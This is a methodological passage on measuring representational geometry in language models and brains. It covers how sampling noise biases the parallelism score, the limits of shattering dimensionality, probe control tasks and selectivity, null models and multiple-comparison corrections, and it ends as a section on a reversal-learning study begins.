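Suppose the activations in the constructed example have 4,096 dimensions, with a noise standard deviation of 1 in each, and there are 15 prompts per condition. The error in each estimated mean then has variance 1/15 in every dimension, so the error in the difference between two means has variance 2/15. Over all 4,096 dimensions, this error adds about 546 to the coding direction's true squared length of 20.

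The errors in the two coding directions are independent, so the dot product stays at 12 on average. The measured PS is therefore about 12/566, or 0.02, although the true value is 0.6. Its standard deviation across sets of prompts is also nearly 0.02, so a researcher could easily conclude that the model has no shared direction for truth.

In general, noise multiplies the true PS by about *L*² / (*L*² + 2*V*/*n*), where *V* is the noise variance summed over all dimensions and *n* is the number of prompts per condition. The table compares noise in every dimension with noise in only 100 dimensions, including those the example uses.

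| Prompts per condition | Measured PS, noise in 4,096 dimensions | Measured PS, noise in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Real activations are usually closer to the right-hand column, because prompts differ from one another mostly along a limited number of directions. But the bias depends on the total variance *V*. If a few directions are very noisy, *V* can be as large as before, and PS then also varies widely from sample to sample. One can check for this bias by comparing 2*V*/*n*, computed from the spread within conditions, with the squared length of the measured coding direction. If the two are nearly equal, the measured direction is mostly noise.

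The bias also makes comparisons unreliable. If the classes move further apart from one layer to the next while the angle between the coding directions stays the same, the measured PS will rise. Ito and colleagues attribute the low PS of their artificial networks during pretraining to heavy noise in the inputs. This bias would produce that effect if the averages were computed from few samples. The PS they measured in brain data may be too low for the same reason.

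Using more prompts is the simplest fix. Reducing the number of dimensions also helps, but it can remove the interaction that PS should detect. Principal component analysis, the usual method, keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. In the constructed example, the variance is 5 along **u**, 5 along **v**, 2 along **w** and 1 everywhere else. Keeping only the top two components discards the interaction, so PS is a perfect 1.

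A cross-validated estimate of the squared length avoids that risk. It is the dot product of two coding directions, each computed from a separate half of each condition's prompts. Because the halves have independent errors, the dot product equals the true squared length on average, and it can replace the inflated one in the denominator of the cosine. With 400 prompts per condition, the estimate is 20 ± 0.9, so PS comes out near 0.6, where the plain calculation gives 0.30. With 15 prompts, the estimate is still unbiased but much noisier, at 20 ± 17. About one estimate in eight would be negative, and no cosine can be computed from those.

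All of this assumes that the errors in different conditions are independent, which is often false for sentences. Researchers commonly make negated statements by inserting "not" into affirmative ones, so the true statement "Paris is in France" becomes the false statement "Paris is not in France". Any peculiarities of the 15 facts in the true affirmative statements then count towards "true" in one coding direction and towards "false" in the other. If all the noise came from content that negation leaves unchanged, the measured PS with 15 prompts would be about −0.94, again for a true value of 0.6. Using different facts for the affirmative and negated statements prevents this.

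Small samples also lower CCGP, but the result is less misleading. In 4,096 dimensions, a difference-of-means probe trained on 15 affirmative statements of each kind classifies about 66% of new affirmative statements correctly and about 60% of negated ones. Both figures are poor, and the first makes it obvious that the probe lacks data, whereas a PS of 0.02 gives no sign that the sample is too small.

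## Shattering dimensionality and probe selectivity when activations have thousands of dimensions

Shattering dimensionality (SD) averages ordinary probe accuracy over all balanced dichotomies, so it describes the whole arrangement of conditions, whereas CCGP and PS each describe one variable.

In the constructed example, probes trained on all four conditions decode truth and polarity with an accuracy of 0.977 each, and the mixed dichotomy, which depends on **w** alone, with an accuracy of 0.841. The shattering dimensionality (SD) is the average of the three, 0.932.

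Changing the length of **w** shows how SD trades off against generalization.

| Length of **w** | Accuracy on the mixed dichotomy | SD | CCGP for truth, matched splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.977 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.882 | 0.966 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.932 | 0.910 |
| 1.5 | 0.933 | 0.963 | 0.758 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.500 |

Lengthening **w** from 0 to 1 raises SD by 0.114 and lowers the CCGP for truth by only 0.067. Lengthening it from 1 to 2 raises SD by another 0.045 but lowers CCGP by 0.410. A slightly distorted square, with a small interaction component, can therefore score well on both measures. In the last row, the four means form a regular tetrahedron. A probe can decode every dichotomy equally well, but training it to detect truth on affirmative statements doesn't help it on negated ones.

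### Mixed selectivity

SD grew out of research on what single neurons respond to. Some neurons respond to one variable, but many respond to several, which neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*. The mixing is linear if the effects of the variables add up. It is nonlinear if the response depends on the combination, as in a neuron that fires only for statements that are both true and negated.

Only nonlinear mixing adds dimensions. If we rotate the square in the constructed example so that every axis picks up some of both **u** and **v**, every "neuron" has mixed selectivity, but the four points still lie in a plane and a linear probe still can't read the mixed dichotomy. For the probe to read it, an axis has to pick up some of **w**. Bernardi and colleagues trace this idea to *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013), which used a similar measure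 of dimensionality and found high values in monkey prefrontal cortex. They add that nonlinear mixing is easy to miss when looking at one neuron at a time, because the linear part dominates most single-neuron responses and the small nonlinear parts matter only when they add up across a population.

The monkeys' reversal-learning task requires this kind of mixing. After the image appeared, SD rose to 0.88 or 0.89 in all three brain areas, while CCGP for context was at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Bernardi and colleagues suspect that nonlinear mixing of image and context explains the rise in dimensionality and perhaps the loss of abstraction. They could not test this because the decision happened too quickly for their data to resolve.

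SD differs from the other common measure of dimensionality, the number of large principal components. In the constructed example, **w** accounts for only a ninth of the variance between the condition means, but a probe would still read the mixed dichotomy almost perfectly if the noise along **w** had a standard deviation of 0.25. In the monkey recordings, SD was already high before the image appeared, while a measure based on principal components was low.

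An average over 35 dichotomies can also hide poor decoding of the important ones. If decoding accuracy for two of the 35 drops from 0.9 to 0.5, SD falls by only 0.02. In one of the two monkeys that Fascianelli and colleagues studied, a probe could decode almost every dichotomy while the cue was on screen, but the exceptions included two named task variables, the shape of the cue and the monkey's previous response.

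### How many groupings a flat boundary can make

How high SD can go depends on the number of dimensions. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for how many ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points. For *N* points in *D* dimensions, and a boundary with a free threshold, the number of separable labellings is

2 × [C(*N*−1, 0) + C(*N*−1, 1) + … + C(*N*−1, *D*)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. A labelling gives each point one of two labels, so there are 2 to the power *N* of them. This total includes unbalanced labellings, and it counts each dichotomy twice, once for each way of naming its two sides.

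The eight conditions of the monkey task have 256 possible labellings. In three dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128, or half of them.

| Dimensions | Separable labellings of 8 points, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 198 |
| 5 | 240 |
| 6 | 254 |
| 7 | 256 |

In general, a boundary with a free threshold can produce every labelling of up to *D* + 1 points, and half the labellings of 2(*D* + 1) points. *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* (Yim, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) gives limits of *D* and 2*D*, which apply to a boundary that must pass through the origin.

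The formula assumes that the points are in *general position*, which in three dimensions means that no three lie on a line and no four lie in a plane. The corners of a cube violate this assumption because each face has four corners in one plane, and a flat boundary can produce only 104 of their 256 labellings. It can produce only seven of the 35 balanced dichotomies. Three of these separate opposite faces, and the other four separate a corner and its three neighbours from the remaining corners.

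Yim and colleagues worked out how such regularity limits a real circuit. Grid cells in the brain fire at regularly spaced positions, and different groups have different spacings, so the combination of active cells identifies a position over a long distance. With spacings of 2 and 3, for instance, six positions in a row have unique codes. But a cell that takes a weighted sum of these inputs and applies a threshold can't fire at just the first two positions. As in the square, this is because the code is a sum of one part for each spacing, with no interaction component. Yim and colleagues show that the range over which a cell can produce every possible firing pattern grows only as the sum of the spacings, though the range of unique codes can grow as their product.

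### Why SD saturates in a language model

A layer of a medium-sized language model has about 4,000 dimensions, and an experiment usually has four, eight or sixteen conditions. By Cover's formula, a flat boundary can then separate the condition means under any two-way labelling, unless the means line up exactly. Shattering dimensionality computed on the means alone is therefore 1 for nearly any layer of any model, including one with random weights.

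Estimated means almost never form an exact parallelogram, even when the true means do. In the constructed example with **w** removed, no linear probe can separate the true means along the mixed dichotomy. But with noise in 4,096 dimensions and 15 prompts per condition, errors in the four estimated means produce a spurious interaction component about 8.3 units long, four times the length of **u**. A probe fitted to these estimated means separates the mixed dichotomy without error.

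Using individual prompts does not prevent meaningless perfect scores if the researcher evaluates the probe on its own training data. A linear probe can separate sixty prompts in 4,096 dimensions under every possible labelling, so its training accuracy is perfect whether the labels mark truth or come from coin flips.

SD is informative only when probes are tested on held-out prompts. The table below gives the expected accuracy of a difference-of-means probe on new prompts from the same conditions, again with noise in 4,096 dimensions.

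| Prompts per condition | Truth or polarity | Mixed dichotomy | SD | SD with **w** removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.681 | 0.548 | 0.637 | 0.621 |
| 100 | 0.855 | 0.617 | 0.776 | 0.737 |
| 1,000 | 0.963 | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.809 |
| Unlimited | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.932 | 0.818 |

With **w** removed, the mixed dichotomy stays at 0.5 regardless of the number of prompts, as expected. But with 15 prompts, SD barely distinguishes codes with an interaction component from codes without one. A low SD in a language model may therefore only mean that the probes had too little data, and the SDs of two layers are comparable only if the probes had the same number of prompts for each.

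Varied prompts also keep SD from saturating. If a single rigid template cut the noise in the constructed example to a third, SD would exceed 0.999 with enough prompts.

Two other changes can bring SD down from its ceiling, but each has a drawback. The first is to use far more conditions. The number of balanced dichotomies then rises from 35 for eight conditions to 6,435 for sixteen and more than 300 million for thirty-two. That is too many to test, so researchers have to sample them, and nearly all the sampled groupings will be meaningless. The second is to reduce the activations to a few dimensions and measure how SD grows as more are added. As with PS, keeping only the top principal components can discard a weak interaction component.

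### Control tasks

Researchers who probe language models have encountered the same flexibility. Suppose a probe reads a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from its activation with 97% accuracy. The activation may encode parts of speech, or it may just encode which word it is, in which case the probe could learn from its training data that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb.

To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained each probe a second time on a *control task*. They gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random label and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. The labels were drawn from the same 45 parts of speech as in the real task, with the same frequencies. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and remembering its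 label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks. The results below are for ELMo's first layer. They compared linear probes with a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small neural network that can learn curved boundaries. By default the MLP had 1,000 hidden units. The constrained versions reduce the activation to 10 numbers before predicting a label.

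| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, constrained | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, constrained | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP can memorize nearly the whole random dictionary. Shrinking it lowers accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point and memorization by 12 points. Smaller training sets and a penalty on large weights also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, does not reliably help, though it was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time.

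On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3, and 93.0 on the control. The control task attached each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The selectivity of −0.7 means that this probe did about as well when it had to memorize the labels, so its accuracy alone is poor evidence that ELMo encodes grammatical structure, though the result doesn't show that ELMo lacks it.

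### One quantity with two readings

If a control task has two labels instead of 45, each random assignment is a dichotomy of the vocabulary, with each distinct word as a condition. Averaging control accuracy over many such assignments gives something very close to shattering dimensionality, although the random groupings need not be exactly balanced. Probing researchers therefore subtract from the probe's score a measure of the same ability that neuroscientists report as the flexibility of the code.

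The two readings can differ widely, as they do for the small digit network that Bernardi and colleagues trained, which has an SD of 0.96. A parity probe on that network can have a selectivity of only about 0.04, even though parity is one of the two variables the network was trained to output. The selectivity is low because the code is rich, so it would be a mistake to discard the parity result on that basis.

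One way to separate the probe's effect on control accuracy from that of the activations is to change one at a time. When Hewitt and Liang replaced the linear probe with an MLP on the same activations, control accuracy rose from 71.2 to 92.8, so the 21.6-point increase came from the probe. When they kept the linear probe and moved from ELMo's first layer to its second, control accuracy fell from 71.2 to 65.2 because word identity was harder to decode from the second layer.

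Selectivity also ranks ELMo's layers differently from accuracy. On parts of speech, the first layer was more accurate, at 97.2 against 96.6, but the second was more selective by 5.4 points. A version of ELMo with untrained recurrent layers reached an accuracy of 96.3, nearly as good as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained version rely heavily on word identity, while those on the second layer have to use something the model learned.

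How to interpret high control accuracy depends on the claim. It weakens the evidence that a layer organizes words by part of speech, because the probe may have simply memorized a label for each word. But if the question is which distinctions the next stage of processing could draw, arbitrary ones should count too, because the next stage could use them. The probe must then be about as simple as the actual next stage, which is roughly true of a linear probe with a threshold but not of a 1,000-unit MLP. Even then, the result shows only what later layers could use. A language model's weights are fixed after training, and most of the groupings a researcher can decode probably correspond to nothing that later layers compute.

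Holding out whole words avoids much of the conflict. Hewitt and Liang note that control accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that occur in the training data, plus correct guesses on the rest. On new words, control accuracy must be at chance for any probe. Accuracy on the real task for new words is a form of CCGP, with words as the conditions, and memorizing the labels of training words can't raise it.

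### Objections to selectivity

Control tasks rest on the assumption that success at random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption with a method that uses a trained prompt, rather than a separate classifier, to make the language model output the part of speech. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. *Probing via Prompting* points out that if the probe alone were responsible for success at random labels, it should be able to learn them from any representation, but it can't if the representation doesn't make the words easy to tell apart. Success at random labels therefore depends partly on the representation, which is also how neuroscientists interpret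 it.

A more radical objection comes from information theory. A layer's activations are computed from the text, so they can't contain more information about a property than the text does. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) credits Pimentel and colleagues (2020) with applying this principle, the data-processing inequality, to probing. On this view, an unlimited probe would do at least as well on the raw text as on any layer. Any layer that preserves word identity also holds complete information about a control task's random labels. Probing therefore measures how easily a particular kind of probe can extract a property, and selectivity compares this with how easily it can extract the random labels. The objection doesn't invalidate SD or CCGP, since both are explicitly about linear readout, but it does mean they can't be described as amounts of information.

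Garg uses the same principle to set a ceiling for each probe. In one experiment, small transformers had to pool the results of several simulated studies. When the kind of data changed, the share of variance that a probe could explain in one intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The maximum share that could be predicted from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Measured between this ceiling and a floor set by simpler inputs, the probe's score rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in explained variance does not by itself indicate a worse representation.

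Voita and Titov proposed another remedy in 2020, based on *description length*, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to compute it is to train the probe on a growing share of the data and, at each stage, add its loss on the next batch to a running total.

Suppose there are two labels and 1,000 distinct words, each of which occurs 20 times. By the end of training, a probe might be perfect on both the real and the control task. But in the control task, nothing predicts a word's label before its first appearance, so encoding the labels takes at least about 1,000 bits. In a real task with a shared direction, the probe may find that direction after a hundred words, and the labels of the other 900 then add very few bits. Like CCGP, description length therefore favors probes that correctly label words they haven't been trained on, and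 it doesn't require random labels. It still depends on the type of probe and on the order and amount of data.

### Measurements in recent language models

Published SD values for the layers of language models are hard to find. Zeng and Wang come closest, computing decoding accuracy for each of the 35 dichotomies in their reversal task from the activations of eleven open Llama and Qwen models. However, they interpret the named dichotomies individually rather than the average accuracy.

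Their procedure also shows how repeated trials can inflate SD. They drew 15 trials from each condition, repeating some trials if a condition had fewer. Copies of one trial could then end up in both the training and the test data, where a probe with many dimensions can classify them correctly under any grouping. This would raise all 35 accuracies but not CCGP, which excludes every trial of the test conditions from training. Sessions ran to as many as 320 trials, so shortages were probably uncommon.

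Selectivity is better documented. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for a word's *lexeme* (the base form that "walk" and "walked" share) and its *inflection* (such as past tense or plural). As a control, they gave each distinct word form a random label.

Linear probes predicted inflection with accuracy of about 0.9 or more at most depths in five of the six languages tested, and with selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. For English lexemes, accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined with depth, while selectivity stayed close to zero throughout. Li and Subramani conclude that the high lexeme accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations.

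That conclusion is hard to draw from selectivity. A lexeme is itself close to an arbitrary label for a word form, because a probe can't use a general rule to learn that "went" belongs with "go". The real task and the control task therefore require nearly the same memorization, and selectivity would be near zero even if every word could be identified perfectly from every layer. The number of labels probably matters too. There are far more lexemes than inflections, so each random label in the lexeme control covers only a few word forms, which makes the control easier to learn. Li and Subramani acknowledge that differences in task difficulty could explain part of the gap. Their comparison between probes is safer because it keeps the task fixed. On average, linear probes were more selective than MLPs for both properties, as they had been in ELMo.

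Li and Subramani found a discrepancy like the one in the monkey recordings. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few principal components accounted for nearly all the variance, yet probes still worked well. The variance was so concentrated because a handful of dimensions had enormous values. In one Qwen model, some activations reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model. The number of large components in such a layer is a poor guide to how many groupings a probe could read from it.

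Other recent work uses "selectivity" for different subtractions. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, without saying that every occurrence of a word must share its label. If each prompt gets its own random label, memorizing those labels doesn't help a probe on new prompts, so control accuracy is at chance and selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus chance.

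*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows the result with small models trained on formal problems such as tracking whether a running count is odd or even. Its controls swap the labels of whole sequences. On the odd-or-even problem, the controls scored between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes were nearly perfect. Like label-shuffle nulls, these controls are a sound check that the labels are related to the activations, but they don't measure how many arbitrary groupings a probe could learn.

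*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Mean selectivity against this second control was 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, which shows that the probes detect more than position. These figures aren't comparable to the 26 points for ELMo's linear probe, which were calculated by subtracting its accuracy on memorized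 random word labels.

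## What scores chance would produce: null models

A CCGP of 0.75 or a PS of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing what scores the same data would give if the structure were absent. A *null model* estimates those scores by destroying that structure, keeping other properties of the data, and repeating the original analysis, usually hundreds of times.

### Why shuffled labels are too weak a test for CCGP

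Ordinary decoding tests whether the activations are related to the labels at all, so shuffling the labels provides a suitable null model. Zeng and Wang permute the dichotomy's labels across trials and rerun the cross-validated classifier on the unchanged activations. This preserves the correlations between dimensions, so the shuffled runs show what accuracy the classifier reaches on those activations by chance.

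Bernardi and colleagues shuffle the condition labels separately for each neuron, which also removes correlations between neurons. To preserve the equivalent correlations in a language model, the shuffle should move whole activation vectors.

Shuffling is a problem for CCGP because it gives every condition the same expected mean, whereas a code can have well-separated conditions without being abstract. Suppose four conditions sit at random positions, far apart compared with the noise. Almost all of each held-out condition's activations then fall on one side of the probe's boundary. A matched split scores 1 if both held-out conditions land on their correct sides, 0 if both land on the wrong sides, and 0.5 if they land on the same side.

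CCGP averages 0.5 over many random arrangements, but it varies widely from one arrangement to another. If the positions come from a Gaussian distribution in a space of many dimensions, CCGP over the two matched splits has a standard deviation of 0.28. It is at least 0.75 in 28% of arrangements and exactly 1 in 11%. With shuffled labels and 200 prompts per condition, the standard deviation is only about 0.02. Compared with shuffled labels, a measured CCGP of 0.75 would therefore look overwhelmingly significant, even though more than a quarter of random arrangements score at least that high.

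*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* simulated a code with a network that randomly mixed the task variables, and cross-condition decoding was at chance for every variable.

Plain shuffling is easier to defend when the data come from many independent brains. *Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory* trained a decoder of visual orientation in one condition, tested it in another, and shuffled the orientation labels 1,000 times. Its test statistic is a one-sample *t*, which compares the average transfer with its variability. If that variability is measured across people, and each person's code were arranged at random, chance alignments that raise transfer would tend to cancel those that lower it, and the large spread would keep *t* small. Adding prompts doesn't have this effect for a single language model, because each new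 prompt only measures the same arrangement again.

A full shuffle can also centre the null on the wrong value. In the constructed example, activations that encode only polarity give an all-splits CCGP of 0.26 for truth. Shuffling all the labels removes polarity too and gives 0.5. Shuffling truth separately among affirmative and negated statements keeps polarity and gives 0.26, which is the right comparison. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* uses a similarly restricted shuffle to test whether decoders generalize to new views of an object, permuting object identity separately within each of 23 transformations.

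### Two geometric nulls

To find the chance level of CCGP, Bernardi and colleagues build random arrangements of the eight conditions:

1. Draw a new mean for each condition from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction.
2. Rescale the new means so that the total variance between conditions matches the data.
3. Take the cloud of trials around each original mean and permute its neuron axes, using a different permutation for each condition.
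4. Centre each cloud on its new mean and recompute CCGP.

The random-position null keeps the overall separation of the conditions and the size and shape of each cloud, but destroys the arrangement of the means and the orientation of the clouds relative to the means and to one another. They define a variable as abstract if its CCGP differs significantly from what this null gives. For each analysis they chose the null with the larger standard deviation, which was the label shuffle for decoding accuracy and PS.

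In a language model, this null can be far too narrow. The same total variance spread evenly over thousands of dimensions leaves very little along any one of them, so the held-out conditions fall close to the boundary and score about 0.5. With the total variance of the constructed example, the null CCGP has a standard deviation of 0.08 in 100 dimensions and 0.013 in 4,096. Real condition means probably vary along far fewer directions, so a fairer null would draw the random means from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations.

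Zeng and Wang use a simpler procedure for both CCGP and PS. They put the activations of each condition in a table with one row per trial and one column per dimension, then shuffle the order of the columns separately for each condition. They recompute the scores with the same splits, standardization and classifier. The shuffle preserves every value, each mean's distance from the origin, and the size and shape of each cloud. But the columns no longer correspond across conditions, so a coding direction found in one condition has no meaning in another.

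Conditions in a transformer layer also share structure unrelated to abstraction. One example is an offset, a large average vector common to all activations. It cancels out of every difference between conditions in the real data, so it affects neither CCGP nor PS there, but it no longer cancels after the permutation.

Suppose every activation in the constructed example includes the same offset, whose entries vary across the 4,096 coordinates with a standard deviation of 2. The true and false affirmative means are 4.47 units apart before the permutation and about 181 units apart after it, and the null CCGP has a standard deviation of 0.23. If the researcher subtracts the offset before permuting, the null's standard deviation is about 0.01 or less. Leaving in this irrelevant offset could easily cause the researcher to miss an abstract code.

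The other shared feature is a few coordinates with very large values or variance, like those in one of the Qwen models. These can make the null for PS too narrow. Suppose one coordinate has a noise standard deviation of 100 in all conditions, and the model does not encode truth. With 15 prompts per condition, sampling error along that coordinate dominates both coding directions, so they are often strongly parallel or strongly opposed by chance. The permutation moves the coordinate to a different column in each condition, so the large errors no longer fall on the same coordinate. The 95th percentile of the null is then about 0.02, and the measured PS exceeds it nearly half the time.

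Principal component analysis, an optional step in Zeng and Wang's pipeline, normally removes the offset by centring the data, but it makes the second problem worse by concentrating the variance in the first few coordinates. *A critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience* (2026) raises the same concern beyond transformers, arguing that a very small subset of units can shape the measured geometry of a whole population, in brains and in deep networks.

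### The chance level of PS when the best pairing counts

Random condition means give an average PS of 0 when the pairing is fixed in advance. Taking the maximum over pairings raises the average, most of all when the means vary along few directions.

Counting gives the average PS expected by chance in the extreme case, where all the means differ along a single coordinate. Every coding direction then points either up or down, so every cosine is 1 or −1. Two true conditions (T) and two false ones (F) can lie along the coordinate in six equally likely orders. In TTFF, FFTT, TFTF and FTFT, at least one pairing makes both coding directions point the same way, so PS is 1. In TFFT and FTTF, neither pairing does, so PS is −1. The average is 1/3. With four true and four false conditions, there are 70 orders and 24 pairings. PS is 1 in 28 of the orders, 0 in 40 and −1/3 in two, so the average is 0.39.

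When the condition means vary equally in *D* dimensions and *D* is large, the best pairing of eight conditions gives an average PS of at most about 0.33/√*D*. This bound comes from treating the 24 pairings as independent, which overstates how much choosing the best one can raise the average PS.

| Dimensions in which the means vary | Average chance PS, four conditions | Average chance PS, eight conditions |
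|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.04 | at most 0.03 |
| 4,096 | 0.006 | at most 0.005 |

A layer with 4,096 dimensions can behave like the first row if one coordinate dominates. Averaging over many samples does not remove this bias, because taking the maximum raises every sample. The column permutation scatters the dominant coordinate and so underestimates the bias. A label shuffle keeps that coordinate in place, so it includes the bias if the maximum is taken for each shuffle.

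### Baselines from the model and the data

One null model is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, run on the same prompts. Random weights preserve much of the similarity between inputs, so two prompts containing "not" will probably still have similar activations. If a variable generalizes as well in the untrained network as in the trained one, training is not needed to explain the result. Untrained baselines can be surprisingly strong, as the untrained version of ELMo was.

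The embedding layer holds the vector the model looks up for each token before combining any of them. High CCGP there means individual words are enough to decode the variable across conditions. But if every prompt ends in a full stop, the final token's embedding is the same for all of them and every score computed from it is at chance, so averaging the embeddings over the whole prompt gives a more useful baseline.

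Zeng and Wang exclude the embedding layer because it mainly reflects fixed token encodings. This justifies leaving it out of an average over layers, but it would also make the layer a useful baseline. They also report no results from an untrained network. Their task limits some wording cues because its stimuli are nonsense words newly drawn for each session.

Random directions are a weaker baseline than differences between randomly chosen groups of prompts. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.016, so almost any two directions estimated from real activations will look significantly aligned if they share a few high-variance coordinates. Differences between random groups of prompts share those coordinates too.

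Researchers also use random directions as controls when they remove part of an activation. Zeng and Wang found that removing the directions for stimulus, response and outcome partly restored CCGP and PS for context, while removing the same number of random directions did not. The number of dimensions removed therefore doesn't explain the effect. But five random directions out of 4,096 contain about 0.1% of the variance on average, so removing them hardly changes the activations. A control that removed the same amount of variance as the original intervention would be stricter.

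One could also compare a named variable's score with the scores of the other 34 dichotomies of the same conditions. Bernardi and colleagues warn against treating the 35 scores as a null distribution, because they all describe the same representation and many of the dichotomies overlap. Any given dichotomy agrees with 16 of the others on six of the eight conditions. If a layer encodes only context, a probe for any of the 16 dichotomies that overlap with context in this way can reach 75% accuracy by reading context. All 35 sets of labels are also combinations of only seven. The comparison can therefore show that context ranks first, but the probability of that happening by chance is not 1/35.

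### What counts as one observation

Prompts from the same dataset share vocabulary, sentence structure and sources of error. Suppose a truth probe gets 75% of 1,000 new statements on five topics right. Treating the statements as independent gives a standard error of 0.014. If accuracy varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error for topics in general is about 0.045. Adding statements on the same five topics would barely reduce this error, so the topic is the unit of analysis.

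Zeng and Wang treat each session of their task as one observation. They average 50 repeats of the geometric analysis within each session, then resample whole sessions to obtain confidence intervals. To build the group null, they draw one null score from each session and average these scores, so the null goes through the same averaging as the data.

However, their 330 sessions come from eleven models, 30 from each, and sessions from the same model share weights. If differences between models accounted for 30% of the variance in a score, the 330 sessions would provide about as much information about models in general as 34 independent ones.

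Pooling also complicates their comparison of sessions in which the model did and did not infer the rule switches. The permutation test shuffles those two labels across all sessions. Larger models made the inference more often, so the comparison is partly between large and small models. Shuffling the labels only within each model would account for this difference.

A significant difference between groups also doesn't mean that either group is above chance. In the lower layers, ordinary decoding accuracy for context was 0.449 in sessions with inference and 0.346 in sessions without it. The difference was significant, but both scores are below the roughly 0.5 that missing information alone should give with balanced classes. Something in the cross-validation may have biased the decoder toward wrong answers, such as test folds that each contained most of one condition. Zeng and Wang sensibly also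 require a score to exceed the 95th percentile of its null before they mark an effect as significant in their main figures.

### Many layers and many dichotomies

Testing 35 dichotomies in each of 32 layers gives 1,120 tests, of which about 56 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Even without formal tests, choosing the best layer inflates the result. If the null CCGP has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the model has the equivalent of ten independent layers, the best layer's score will average 0.65 by chance. Choosing the layer on one set of data and measuring the score on another avoids this inflation.

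Zeng and Wang correct for testing 35 dichotomies with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. The procedure ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*th one with 0.05 × *i*/35. With 10,000 permutations, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/10,001, which becomes 0.0035 after correction if only one dichotomy reaches it. They report this corrected value for context PS before the stimulus appears. It is limited by the number of permutations, so the true value could be much smaller.

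This correction doesn't account for the choice of layer. Dividing the 5% threshold by all 1,120 tests would, but getting a small enough *p*-value would then take more than 22,000 permutations. That threshold would also be too strict, because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

A maximum-statistic test deals with both problems. Each shuffle applies the same permutation of labels to every layer, and the researcher records the highest of the 1,120 resulting scores. An observed score is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. When some scores vary more than others under the null, the researcher should first express each one in standard deviations from its own null mean. The test also works with a geometric null, as long as each random arrangement preserves the similarity between layers.

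Planning a few comparisons in advance reduces the number of tests. Bernardi and colleagues had registered their interest in context, value and action beforehand.

### Matching the null to the question

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Can a probe decode the variable at all? | Shuffle the labels across whole prompts |
| Does a probe transfer better than it would between conditions at random positions? | Geometric null with the covariance of the activations |
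| Is PS higher than sampling error and the choice of pairing would make it? | Label shuffle that takes the same maximum over pairings |
| Are the words enough to produce the score? | Embeddings averaged over the prompt |
| Are the architecture and the prompts enough, without training? | Untrained network |
| Is one variable more abstract than other groupings of the same conditions? | Its rank among the other dichotomies, without a *p*-value |
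| Is SD too high for a code with no interaction component? | Simulated boxes with the same CCGP, as in the monkey study |
| Does the geometry differ between successful and unsuccessful sessions? | Permute the session labels within each model |

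## A reversal-learning task given to language models

In a June 2026 preprint, Zeng and Wang recreated the human reversal-learning experiment of Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) in text to test whether a language model's activations become more abstract when the model infers a hidden rule. The study is the most direct application of the neuroscience measures to language models so far. It is also affected by several of the distortions described above, and some of its main results look different once we account for them.

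### Four pseudowords and two hidden contexts

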